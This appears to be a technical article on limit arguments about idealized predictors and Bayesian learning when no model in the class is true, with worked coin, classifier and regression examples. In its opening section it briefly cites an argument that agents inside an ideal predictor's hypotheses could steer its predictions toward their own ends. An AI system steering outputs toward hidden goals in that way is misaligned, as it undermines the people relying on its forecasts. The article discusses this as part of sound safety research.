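# Limit Arguments about Idealized Predictors under Model Misspecification

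## Limit arguments and what they assume

In the study of AI safety, a limit argument derives a property of real AI systems from what would be true of an ideal one with unlimited data, computation or hypotheses. Most such arguments concern predictors, which are systems that assign probabilities to what comes next or to the answer to a query. Large language models are the usual example. Both reassuring and alarming limit arguments rely on the same body of theorems, which assume that the true explanation of the learner's data is among its hypotheses. Real learners almost never meet this assumption, so it matters whether the arguments still hold without it.

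### Scoring a predictor

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far (the context). The probability it assigns to a whole document is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the document's tokens, each given the tokens before it. So a predictor is also a probability distribution over sequences, and theorists use the two descriptions interchangeably.

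The usual score in training is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is one bit for a token that was given probability 1/2, about ten bits for one given probability 1/1000, and infinite for one given probability 0.

Suppose that outcomes x really come from a distribution p, while the predictor uses q. Averaging the log loss over p, and adding and subtracting log p(x), gives

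−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The left side is the expected log loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which even a predictor that used p itself would incur. The second sum is the KL divergence of q from p, the expected extra loss from predicting with q when p is true. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. A predictor that always assigns heads a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit per toss, so the KL divergence is 0.19 bits per toss.

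Since the entropy does not depend on q, lowering the expected log loss means lowering the KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. If q is unrestricted, the expected log loss is therefore minimized by the true distribution p.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the asymmetry matters for safety. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point to cases like the following. A trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.0014 bits when the person's behavior counts as the truth, but it is infinite when the imitator's does, because the imitator sometimes does what the person never would. Training on the person's behavior can be expected to make only the first divergence small.

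### Predicting with a class of models

A Bayesian predictor starts from a model class, the set of distributions to which it gives some weight. Each model m has a prior weight w(m), and the weights sum to one. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to D (the likelihood) and rescales:

w(m | D) = w(m) · m(D) / Σ w(m′) · m′(D).

These new weights are the posterior. The posterior predictive is the average of the models' next predictions, weighted by the posterior. If the class holds a fair coin and a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads, at equal prior weights, then two heads in a row move the weights to about 0.31 and 0.69, and the posterior predictive for a third head is about 0.67. This falls between the two coins' chances of heads, so it matches neither model in the class.

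In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified when some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified when none does. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the model class contains that process. Jewson starts the review from the position that the models used in real Bayesian analyses almost never represent exactly how the data arose.

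### The common form

Stripped of detail, a limit argument about predictors runs like this:

1. In the limit, the predictor equals the true distribution, or the exact posterior.
2. That ideal object has property S.
3. So a good real predictor nearly has S.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make an optimistic limit argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that an honest predictor doesn't need to have goals in the world it predicts, and that with enough computation, their proposed Scientist AI Predictor approaches an exact posterior and provides whatever safety that posterior would provide as a guardrail.

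*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) makes a pessimistic limit argument that an ideal predictor would give significant weight to hypotheses containing intelligent agents, and that those agents could steer its predictions toward their own ends.

The two conclusions are opposed, but the inferences have the same form, so anyone who accepts the step from ideal to real in one case needs a reason to reject it in the other. The step works only if S weakens gradually as the predictor moves away from the ideal, and some properties don't weaken gradually. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to an ideal Bayesian one in expected log loss and still make large errors in an environment that the prior gave little weight.

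### Three different limits

"In the limit" can mean more data, more compute, or a richer model class, and each reduces a different source of error. In their analysis of learning from finite data, Li and Teng bound a learned predictor's average excess error over the ideal by a sum of three terms. The representation error is the smallest KL divergence from the target that any member of the class achieves, and only a richer class reduces it. The optimization error is the amount by which training falls short of the best fit within the class, and more compute or a better search can reduce it. The finite-sample term shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but more data do not reduce the other two terms.

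(The error in that bound is squared error, for a reason that shows how unforgiving log loss can be. A learned predictor may give probability zero to an event merely because the event was missing from its training set. Its expected KL divergence can then be infinite at every finite amount of data.)

The ideal object also differs from argument to argument. Bengio and colleagues aim at the posterior given a fixed dataset, and more computation brings their predictor closer to it. They add that this posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. More computation can't fix these errors, because even an exact calculation of the posterior would use the same model class, data and prior.

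Collecting more data generally does not alleviate misspecification. Jewson contrasts this with the influence of the prior, which declines in ordinary parametric models as the sample grows, so a poor choice of prior tends to matter less.

As a toy example, suppose the class contains nine coins, with chances of heads of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, at equal prior weights, and the true sequence alternates between heads and tails. No coin in the class models alternation. The posterior settles on the fair coin because it is the KL-closest model, the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. Even a child could spot the pattern within ten tosses, but the Bayesian predictor keeps giving heads a probability of about one half. After a million tosses it has lost a million bits, plus at most about three. All of that loss was avoidable, since a perfectly regular sequence has no entropy.

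If we add one more model, "alternate, starting with heads", with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the predictor's total loss on the same sequence is at most ten bits, however long the sequence is.

### The theorem for the realizable case

Behind that figure of ten bits stands the classic result on Bayesian prediction. Write ξ for the mixture, the weighted sum of all the models in a countable class, and suppose that the true distribution μ is one of them, with prior weight w. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every sequence x

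ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), and therefore ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The expectation of the left side under μ is the KL divergence of the mixture from the truth over the whole sequence. This equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so that sum is at most ln(1/w) for a sequence of any length.

*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2003) sets out this argument and its consequences. Because the total error over unlimited time is bounded, the predictions must converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. If the truth has prior weight w, the expected number of times that the mixture's probability for a given symbol is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For a prior weight of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors larger than 0.1 is less than 700 over the entire sequence.

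Hutter explicitly assumes that the class contains μ and that the predictor's actions do not influence the environment. Part of the result holds without the assumption about μ, because the underlying inequality applies to every model in the class, true or not. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the mixture's regret against any model, meaning its total log loss minus that model's, is at most the logarithm of one over the model's prior weight. This bound holds on every individual sequence and does not refer to a true distribution. In the million-toss example, the mixture satisfied the bound by staying within about three bits of the best coin, but the best coin was useless. A limit argument usually needs a guarantee relative to the world, which low regret relative to the class does not provide.

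### Solomonoff induction

One response is to make the class large enough to include every plausible candidate. Hutter takes this approach, remarking that requiring the class to contain the truth is no serious constraint if the class is large enough. The best-known example is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its class is essentially all computable distributions, meaning every process that a computer program could generate given a supply of random bits. Each distribution gets a prior weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program.

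With that weight, the theorem limits the total expected KL divergence from any computable truth to about K bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the corresponding bound on squared error, which also grows with K, not with the length of the sequence. For a fully determined sequence, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the total number of prediction errors is at most about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates it. The predictor would therefore make at most about 1,400 errors on an infinite sequence generated by a thousand-bit program.

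Nobody can run this predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol.

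Every predictor that runs on a computer therefore fails on some computable sequences. Enlarging the class changes which sequences these are but doesn't eliminate them. Later formalizations of Solomonoff's work widened the class to certain "semi-measures", whose probabilities may sum to less than one. The resulting mixture belongs to this wider class, but Sterkenburg shows that its next-symbol predictions are still not computable.

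An ideal predictor can have properties that its approximations lack, so the common reply that real systems can approximate the ideal needs care. Neth (2022) gives an example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. The Solomonoff prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and its defenders answer that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because the different versions converge. Neth points out that computable approximations to those versions do not always converge. This is a small example of the gap between steps 2 and 3 of a limit argument.

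### How real predictors miss the truth

Finite capacity and finite computation are the most obvious sources of misspecification. A network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some distributions, and training may never reach some of those. A distribution that no feasible training run would find is effectively outside the model class.

The data can also cause problems. The text that users type next year will not follow last year's distribution, so a model class whose members each describe one fixed source contains no correct account of both years. Some records contain errors, and some contain deliberate falsehoods. Jewson notes that statisticians may attribute an outlier to the data or to a model that lacks a component for it. The log loss is the same in either case, and because it is unbounded, a few outliers can change the fit substantially.

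The predictor is also part of the world it predicts. A published forecast of a bank run can start one. This violates Hutter's assumption that actions do not affect the environment. Putnam's construction is the adversarial extreme, a world where each outcome depends on the predictor's forecast and is always the one the predictor rated less likely. Solomonoff induction does not solve this problem. Its exact predictor is not computable, so a world whose events depended on that predictor's exact outputs would in general not be computable either, and would fall outside its hypothesis class.

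Misspecification does not always prevent good prediction. Leike considers a coin whose chance of heads is an incomputable number. No computable model of the coin is exactly right, but models with rational biases come arbitrarily close, and Solomonoff induction still predicts well. The effect of misspecification depends on how close the model class comes to the truth, and in which respects.

### Two meanings of "model class"

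For a language model, "model class" can mean two things, and conflating them leads to faulty arguments. During training, the class is the set of distributions the network can express as its weights vary. At run time the weights are fixed, and the relevant class is a set of hypotheses about the context, such as that it is a legal brief, a chess game, or the work of a careless programmer.

Li and Teng describe how the two connect. If each training sequence is generated by drawing a task and then drawing text from that task, the true distribution of training text is a mixture over tasks. The decomposition of log loss above implies that a network that reaches the minimum must reproduce this mixture. The mixture's next-token probabilities are posterior predictives, with each task's frequency in training as its prior weight. Such a network would therefore carry out Bayesian inference about its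 context, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Misspecification can occur at either level without the other. A network too small to express the mixture is misspecified in training, even if every later prompt comes from a familiar task. A network that matched the mixture exactly would not be misspecified in training, but it could still be given a prompt from a source that no mixture of its training tasks describes. "More data" means more documents during training and a longer prompt at run time. If no hypothesis in the run-time class fits the source of the prompt, a longer prompt gives the network more evidence for choosing among wrong hypotheses.

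## Where learning ends up when no model in the class is true

When all of a Bayesian predictor's models are wrong, its posterior still usually concentrates on the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence as data accumulate. This is the main positive result about learning under misspecification. For a class of two models, it follows directly from the law of large numbers.

### Why the closest model wins

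Take two models, a and b, and suppose that the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a true distribution p that matches neither. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior odds is

ln( w(a | D) / w(b | D) ) = ln( w(a) / w(b) ) + Σ ln( a(xᵢ) / b(xᵢ) ).

Now divide both sides by n. The prior term is a constant, so its share shrinks to zero. The sum becomes an average over the observations, which tends to its expected value under p. Since ln(a/b) equals ln(p/b) minus ln(p/a), that expected value is

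KL(p, b) − KL(p, a),

where KL(p, m) is the divergence of model m from the truth. If a is closer, the difference is positive and the odds in its favor grow exponentially with n. A lopsided prior only delays this. The absolute size of the divergences doesn't matter either, so a very bad model can win by an astronomical margin if its rival is slightly worse.

For example, suppose the true coin is fair and the class contains two coins, with chances of heads of 0.3 and 0.8 and equal prior weights. Using natural logarithms, the divergences are 0.087 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) per toss for the 0.3 coin and 0.223 for the 0.8 coin, a difference of 0.136. If 100 tosses split evenly, the odds for the 0.3 coin are e to the power 13.6, or about 800,000 to 1. The predictor then gives heads a probability of about 30%, and further tosses concentrate its weight even more on the 0.3 coin.

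(An even split is not guaranteed, of course. With 57 or more heads in 100 tosses, which happens about one time in ten, the 0.8 coin would be ahead. After 1,000 tosses the chance of that is below one in ten thousand.)

In this example, learning makes the predictions worse. Before the first toss, the equal weights give heads a probability of 55%, which diverges from the truth by only 0.005 nats per toss. The posterior then moves the probability to 30%, which raises the divergence to 0.087. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) shows that the divergence of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the models' own divergences, and that the gain from averaging is larger the more the models disagree. Here the two models' divergences average 0.155, against 0.005 for the averaged prediction, and this gain is lost when the posterior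 settles on one coin.

Weights of 60% and 40% would make the prediction exactly right, but Bayes' rule does not hold the weights at those values. Because the prior assumes that one of the two coins produced all the tosses, updating shifts weight toward whichever coin fits them better.

### From two models to infinitely many

The argument above compares two models at a time, but the classes of interest are infinite. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the first general result. Under conditions that Shalizi describes as rather strong, the posterior ends up inside what Berk called the asymptotic carrier, the set of models with the smallest divergence from the truth among those the prior allows. This set can contain several models, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to fixed weights on them. Berk (1970),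 *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. They assume independent observations and a best model with finite divergence, which rules out a best model that gives probability zero to things that happen. Their theorem then has two main conditions:

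- The prior must give enough weight to models that predict almost as well as the best one.
- The class must not be too complex. A limited number of sets must cover the models at any given distance from the best one, and the data must be able to distinguish each set from the best model with an error probability that falls exponentially.

How fast the posterior concentrates depends on how strongly the two conditions hold. For mixtures of bell curves, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to log n/√n, only slightly slower than the usual 1/√n for a model with a few parameters. If several models tie for best, the posterior concentrates near the set of tied models. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example of a tie, the true distribution is a bell curve centered at 0, and the class allows only centers at or below −1 or at or above 1.

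The condition on complexity is needed because the law of large numbers applies to each model separately and doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for all of them at once. Shalizi illustrates this with models that memorize. Suppose that for every finite string of symbols, the class contains a model that repeats that string forever. Whatever the first thousand symbols are, one of these models gave them probability one. The next few symbols will almost certainly contradict it, but by then another memorizer fits the longer string perfectly. Every memorizer is a terrible model in the long run, but at any given time one of them has the highest likelihood in the class. To prevent this, the class must exclude such models or the prior must give them so little weight that they never dominate.

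*Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models* (De Blasi and Walker, 2012) gives a test for whether the weight is small enough. The test is to divide the class into small regions, raise each region's prior probability to a power between 0 and 1, and check that the results have a finite sum. Raising to such a power inflates small probabilities. For example, a hundred probabilities of 0.01 sum to 1, but their square roots sum to 10. So a prior fails the test if it spreads its weight too evenly over too many regions.

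When the model is correctly specified, passing the test for a single power is enough. For the misspecified case, De Blasi and Walker's theorem requires passing it for every power below one half, with regions whose size depends on the power. They recommend designing the prior for the misspecified case, since nobody knows in advance which case applies. This may require little extra, because in two families of priors that they work through, the condition already known to suffice under correct specification also suffices under misspecification.

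Another difficulty is that two models can have nearly the same log loss and still be very different distributions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, construct a case where the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best model spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 2. The other models put almost half their probability between 0 and 1 and the rest between 1 and 1.5. Their log loss gets arbitrarily close to the best model's, so a prior on them satisfies the condition about weight near the best model, but the distributions themselves never approach it. No observation falls above 1, so no amount of data can reveal the difference.

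Ramamoorthi and colleagues also show that prior weight near the best model is enough by itself when the class is convex or compact. A class is convex if any average of its members is also a member, and compact, roughly, if finitely many small regions cover it. Both results use a measure of distance that ignores places where data never fall. They therefore don't constrain the predictor's behavior there, which depends on the prior and the model class.

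### Text and other dependent data

These results assume independent observations. That is reasonable for whole documents drawn at random from a fixed collection, so the theorems can describe an idealized Bayesian learner that treats each training document as one observation. But the assumption fails for the tokens within a document or a long prompt, because they depend on one another.

Shalizi extends the theory to dependent data by replacing the law of large numbers with a property from information theory called asymptotic equipartition. Under this property, each model's average log loss per symbol, measured relative to that of the true process, converges to a long-run value called the model's divergence rate. The property holds for many sources whose statistics are stable over time, but it is less plausible for a conversation whose subject keeps changing.

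The conclusion has the same form as before. If a model's divergence rate exceeds the best rate in the class by d, its posterior density shrinks roughly as e^(−dt) after t symbols. A set of models loses all its posterior weight if its best rate is worse than the best rate in the class. But the conditions are harder to check because they involve both the prior and the unknown source. A prior that satisfies them when the class is slightly wrong may fail them when the class is badly wrong.

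A further theorem shows that the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions, between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol is eventually no larger than the best divergence rate in the class. Shalizi states this bound for every step after some point, but for dependent data it can only hold on average, because the divergence rate is itself an average over contexts. Suppose a phrase occurs once in ten thousand tokens and has only one possible continuation. If the best model gives that continuation a probability of 1/100, this adds less than 0.0005 nats per token to the model's divergence rate, but the prediction is badly wrong every time the phrase appears.

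A model can predict very well on average and still misrepresent the source. Shalizi's example is the "even process," a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the next symbol must be another 1, while after an even number both symbols are equally likely. The model class contains every model that bases its predictions on a fixed number of preceding symbols and gives every continuation a positive probability. None of these models is correct, because a block of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory, and without the start of the block there is no way to determine whether its length so far is odd or even.

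Models with longer memories come ever closer to the truth, so no model in the class is best. The posterior keeps shifting toward longer memories, and the average prediction error goes to zero. But every model in the class gives a positive probability to the sequence 0, 1, 0, which can never occur, so at every stage the posterior is certain that an impossible sequence is possible. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that a predictor's hypotheses are true, which matters for any proposal to infer facts about the world from those hypotheses.

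### A guarantee for every sequence

Unlike the results so far, the regret bound does not assume that the data come from a probability distribution. Because the mixture ξ satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w(m) · m(x) for every model m in the class, its total log loss exceeds that of m by at most ln(1/w(m)) on every sequence x, even one chosen by an adversary. If the two coins have equal weights, the mixture's total log loss is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, above that of whichever coin has done better so far.

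In a continuous class a single model usually has prior weight zero, which makes the bound useless, but the same inequality can be applied to a set of models. If the set has total prior weight W, the mixture's loss is at most ln(1/W) more than the average loss of the models in the set. In some cases the regret can be calculated exactly. With a uniform prior over all possible biases of a coin, the regret against the best bias after n tosses is at most ln(n + 1), which is about 14 nats for a million tosses.

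Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, study prediction from a wrong model class with independent data. They use the fact that the mixture's probability for a whole dataset is the product of its successive one-step predictions, so a bound on the total loss also bounds the average loss per prediction. They show that the expected excess loss over the best model, averaged over time, has an upper bound that shrinks to zero. The only requirement on the prior is that it put enough weight near the best model.

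So a predictor can match the best model in its class under weaker conditions than those that make its posterior concentrate. Memorizing models, for example, may hold most of the posterior weight at times, but a model gains weight only by predicting well, and the regret bound limits the predictor's total excess loss when that model fails. There is no matching lower bound on regret, because a mixture can predict better than every one of its members, as the two-coin predictor did before its first toss.

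### What the best model is best at

When the class contains the truth, learning brings the predictor close to it, and Hutter's bound keeps the total expected error finite over unlimited time. Under misspecification, the predictor gets close only to the best model in the class, and the gap between that model and the truth remains. The two-coin predictor therefore loses an extra 0.087 nats on every toss, or about 87,000 nats after a million tosses.

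When no model in the class is true, a predictor's confidence and its agreement with other predictors are also poor evidence that it is right. The predictor here becomes almost certain of the 0.3 coin, though that hypothesis is false. It is also miscalibrated, since events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen half the time. Agreement between people with different priors, which statisticians often find reassuring, can arise simply because they share a model class. Two predictors with very different prior weights on these coins would come to agree on 30% as data accumulate for this reason.

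"Best" here means lowest expected log loss, so the best model may not be the safest or most useful. Suppose that heads means a valve has failed, and that the true chance of heads is 0.555. The 0.8 model has the lower expected squared error because it is slightly nearer the true chance, but the 0.3 model has the lower expected log loss, by 0.013 nats per toss. Chance can hide such a small difference for thousands of tosses, but after a hundred thousand the posterior will almost certainly have settled on the 0.3 model. An engineer who fears missed failures would much rather have the 0.8 model, but Bayes' rule does not account for that preference. If the true chance had been in the class, both losses would have selected it. Jewson explains that many loss functions that lead to the same answer when the model is right lead to different answers when it is wrong.

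Misspecification changes the first premise of a limit argument. The predictor no longer approaches the truth or a posterior that includes it, so the lowest-loss model available must have whatever property the argument needs. An argument that ideal prediction is honest, or that it is dangerous, would need a reason to think the same of this model.

Learning can still recover part of the truth when every model in the class is false. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider fitting a curve to noisy measurements with a model that wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise. For such a model, log loss amounts to squared error, and the curve that minimizes expected squared error is the true average response, whatever the shape of the noise. Under their conditions, the posterior therefore converges to the right curve. The fitted model can still be far off about how often extreme measurements occur.

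## Posteriors that do not settle, or are too sure

Under misspecification, the posterior usually concentrates on the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. This can fail when several models tie for closest or when the model class is too complex. Even when the posterior does concentrate this way, it can be too narrow or too wide to reflect the actual uncertainty.

### Two equally wrong coins

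Suppose the true coin is fair and the class contains two coins, with chances of heads of 0.3 and 0.7 and equal prior weights. Both are equally far from the truth. Every head adds ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.847, to the log odds in favor of the 0.7 coin, and every tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, and their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

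The posterior probability of one coin exceeds 99% whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by six or more. This happens in about 62% of runs after 100 tosses and about 96% after 10,000. In roughly half of runs of 10,000 tosses, the odds in favor of one coin are above 10²⁴ to 1. The predictor is then almost certain of one of two false hypotheses, and which one depends only on chance.

The predictor starts with equal weights on the two coins, which gives a prediction of exactly 0.5. It will keep returning to even odds as the tosses continue, but less and less often. In half of all runs of 10,000 tosses, the coin that leads at the end has led throughout at least the last 5,000. Over the whole run, the predictor loses on average about 840 nats more than if it had kept its initial weights.

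None of this contradicts Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 theorem, which guarantees only that the posterior will concentrate near the set of tied models, because here that set is the entire class.

Exact ties are unusual, but near ties cause similar trouble. If the true chance of heads is 0.505, the 0.7 coin is the better model, yet after 10,000 tosses there is still about a 15% chance that the predictor is more than 99% sure of the worse one. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) uses coins of 0.2 and 0.8 to show that misspecification slows learning even without a near tie. If the true chance is 0.6, the 0.2 coin fits the first 50 tosses at least as well as the 0.8 coin about one time in ten. If the 0.8 coin were exactly right, this would be thousands of times rarer.

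An easy fix for coins is to add all the biases in between to the class, but larger problems often have no such fix.

### Lucky classifiers

The two-coin posterior keeps its mass on the best models available. But in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove that a posterior can keep its mass on bad models forever, even when the class contains a better model with fixed positive prior weight.

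The problem is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. Bayes' rule does not apply directly to a classifier, because a classifier outputs a label and not a probability. The standard conversion assumes that each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for every input. The prior then covers both the classifiers and their error rates.

Grünwald and Langford construct a case with one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones, each of which reads its own feature. Suppose the good one errs on 20% of examples and the bad ones on 30%. Every bad classifier is right on easy examples. On hard examples, each is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others, so 60% of examples must be hard to produce the 30% error rate. The assumption that a classifier errs equally often on every input is then false, so no model in the class is true.

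The outcome follows from counting bits. After m examples, about 0.6m of them hard, a given bad classifier has made no errors with probability 2^(−0.6m), so there is probably an error-free one among the first 2^(0.6m). The theorem covers priors that decline slowly, giving the k-th classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, so this classifier starts with a penalty of about 0.6m bits. The data add almost nothing to it. The good classifier's starting penalty is fixed, but its errors add 0.72 bits per example, the entropy of a coin with a 20% chance of heads. The error-free classifier's total penalty is therefore smaller by about 0.12 bits per example, or about 120 bits after a thousand examples.

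A bad classifier that has done well by luck still errs on 30% of new examples, like the other bad classifiers. Another bad classifier then replaces it, as happens with the memorizing models in Shalizi's example.

Anyone who acts on the single most probable classifier therefore keeps making errors 30% of the time, however much data arrive. With other proportions of hard examples, this error rate can be anything up to 36%, while the good classifier's is 20%. Averaging over the whole posterior may help, but the proof still allows its error rate to stay near 26%, and Grünwald and Langford suspect that it is actually as high as the single classifier's. They also prove that the Bayesian error rate, averaged over time, can't exceed the entropy, in bits, of the best classifier's error rate. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, this limit is about 29%.

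A better prior over classifiers would not necessarily help, because the result holds even if the best classifier is drawn from the prior being used. A simple non-Bayesian rule succeeds with the same prior and data. It uses each classifier's training errors and prior weight to compute an upper bound on its error rate, then picks the classifier with the lowest bound. The Bayesian failure comes from converting classifiers into probability models that misdescribe where the errors fall.

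### Linear regression with easy points

That construction is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behavior in simulations of ordinary linear regression. Their models predict an outcome y as a weighted sum of features plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. Each model uses the first k features, where k ranges from 0 to 50, or to 100 in a second version, and the prior favors models with fewer features.

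A fair coin decides how the simulation generates each data point. Half the time, all the features and the outcome are exactly zero. Otherwise the features are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1, and

y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise with variance 0.05.

The only false assumption is that the noise has constant variance, since the easy points have no noise. The class contains the correct formula for the average of y, which uses four features with coefficients of 0.1. This formula with a noise variance of 0.025 is the KL-closest model. It also has the lowest expected squared error in the class, 0.025. The easy points lie exactly where this model predicts, so one would expect them to help.

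The easy points made Bayesian averaging perform badly. Over 30 runs, the posterior favored models with far too many features, and the squared error was, by van Ommen's account, about three times the best model's until the sample reached 100 points. The predictor was also overconfident, as its actual squared error was larger than the error it predicted. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data when 100 features were allowed than when 50 were. In a control experiment with constant noise and no easy points, Bayesian averaging did very well, and allowing more features did no harm.

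Grünwald and van Ommen think the trend strongly suggests that the posterior would fail forever with infinitely many features, but they do not claim to have proved it. They report that one of De Blasi and Walker's conditions for convergence does not hold in their setting. The overfitting persisted across many variations. It was the same with a uniform prior on the number of features, and weaker but still present when the easy points varied slightly. One published method for choosing the prior worked well when half the points were easy but failed when the share was slightly higher. They also cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in temperature records from Seattle and air pollution data from London.

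In *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) attributes part of the problem to the prior. She calculates that the prior settings for the coefficients and the noise variance have too much influence at a sample size of 100, and that weaker settings would bring the center of the posterior close to the best model. But she analyzes data in which the noise has two positive levels and no points sit at the origin, so her calculation leaves out the easy points, which cause the problem in the original experiment.

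### How bad models make a good mixture

The regret bound still applies to this experiment, so the predictor's log loss had to be good even while its squared error was poor. In one run, the Bayesian mixture's log loss was more than 30 nats lower than the best model's after about 90 data points. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression.

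For a single regression model, low log loss and low squared error go together. If its expected squared error is E and its noise variance is σ², its expected log loss is

E / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For a given σ², a lower log loss means a lower E. But this formula does not hold for an average of several models. At the easy points all the features are zero, so even models with very different coefficients predict y near zero. Models with many features also fit the noisy points too closely, so their noise variances are small. Their average is therefore sharply peaked at the easy points, and the reduction in log loss there is larger than the increase elsewhere.

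For example, a predictor could have a variance of 0.0025 at the easy points and 0.15 at the others, where its average prediction is so far off that its expected squared error is also 0.15. Its overall squared error is then 0.075, three times the best model's. But its log loss is lower by an average of 0.38 nats per point, because it is 1.15 nats lower at each easy point and only 0.40 nats higher at each of the others.

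This can happen only if the model class is not convex. In a convex class, the mixture is also a member, so it can't have a lower expected log loss than the best model, and it can have a low excess loss only if it predicts much as the best model does. In a non-convex class, an average of bad models may be closer to the truth than any single model in the class, so the posterior can satisfy the regret bound without approaching the best model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this bad misspecification.

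The two-coin class is not convex, since it lacks the fair coin halfway between. Regression models with bell-curve noise are not convex either, though they may look it because the average of two straight lines is a straight line. The average of two bell curves with different centers is not a bell curve, and may have two peaks. Making such a regression model convex would require allowing noise shaped like any mixture of bell curves, which van Ommen considers impractical.

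In an earlier version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) conclude that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. They recommend giving the data less weight in the update when the goal is to minimize squared error or to judge how reliable the predictions are.

### Intervals of the wrong width

With a few parameters and plenty of data, the posterior normally does settle around the best model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, work out its shape. For a model with one parameter, let θ* be the KL-closest value and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that gives the data the highest probability. In large samples of independent observations, the posterior is close to a bell curve centered on θ̂, with variance

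1 / (nV).

Here n is the sample size and V is the curvature of the expected log loss at θ*, a measure of how sharply the loss rises on either side. The estimate θ̂ also varies from one sample to the next, and its variance around θ* is approximately

J / (nV²),

where J is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log loss at θ*. With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the second formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

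When the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances agree. This is the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and it explains why 95% posterior intervals contain the true parameter about 95% of the time in large samples. Under misspecification, J and V generally differ. The posterior is still centered in the right place, but its width no longer matches the estimate's actual error.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's example is a bell curve with an unknown center and an assumed variance of 1. Suppose the true variance is 4. The log loss for an observation x is (x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so V is 1. Its slope is θ − x, so J is 4. A 95% posterior interval extends 1.96/√n to either side of the estimate, but the estimate's standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore contains the true center only when the estimate falls within 0.98 standard deviations of it, which happens 67% of the time.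 The figure is 16% if the true variance is 100 and above 99.9% if it is 1/4. The sample size cancels out, so more data narrow the interval without changing how often it contains the true center.

Ignoring dependence between observations has the same effect. If every observation appears four times in the dataset and the model treats the copies as independent, the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval is again right 67% of the time.

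The sandwich formula would correct the interval for the center, but not the predictions. The true variance is 4, but the model still uses a variance of about 1 for the next observation, so its 95% prediction interval also contains that observation only 67% of the time.

### The best fit and the quantity of interest

A corrected interval describes uncertainty about θ*, the best-fitting value, which may not be the quantity of interest. For example, an economist may want the average effect of a treatment, which can differ from θ* even with unlimited data if the model is misspecified. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian should treat the two as equal.

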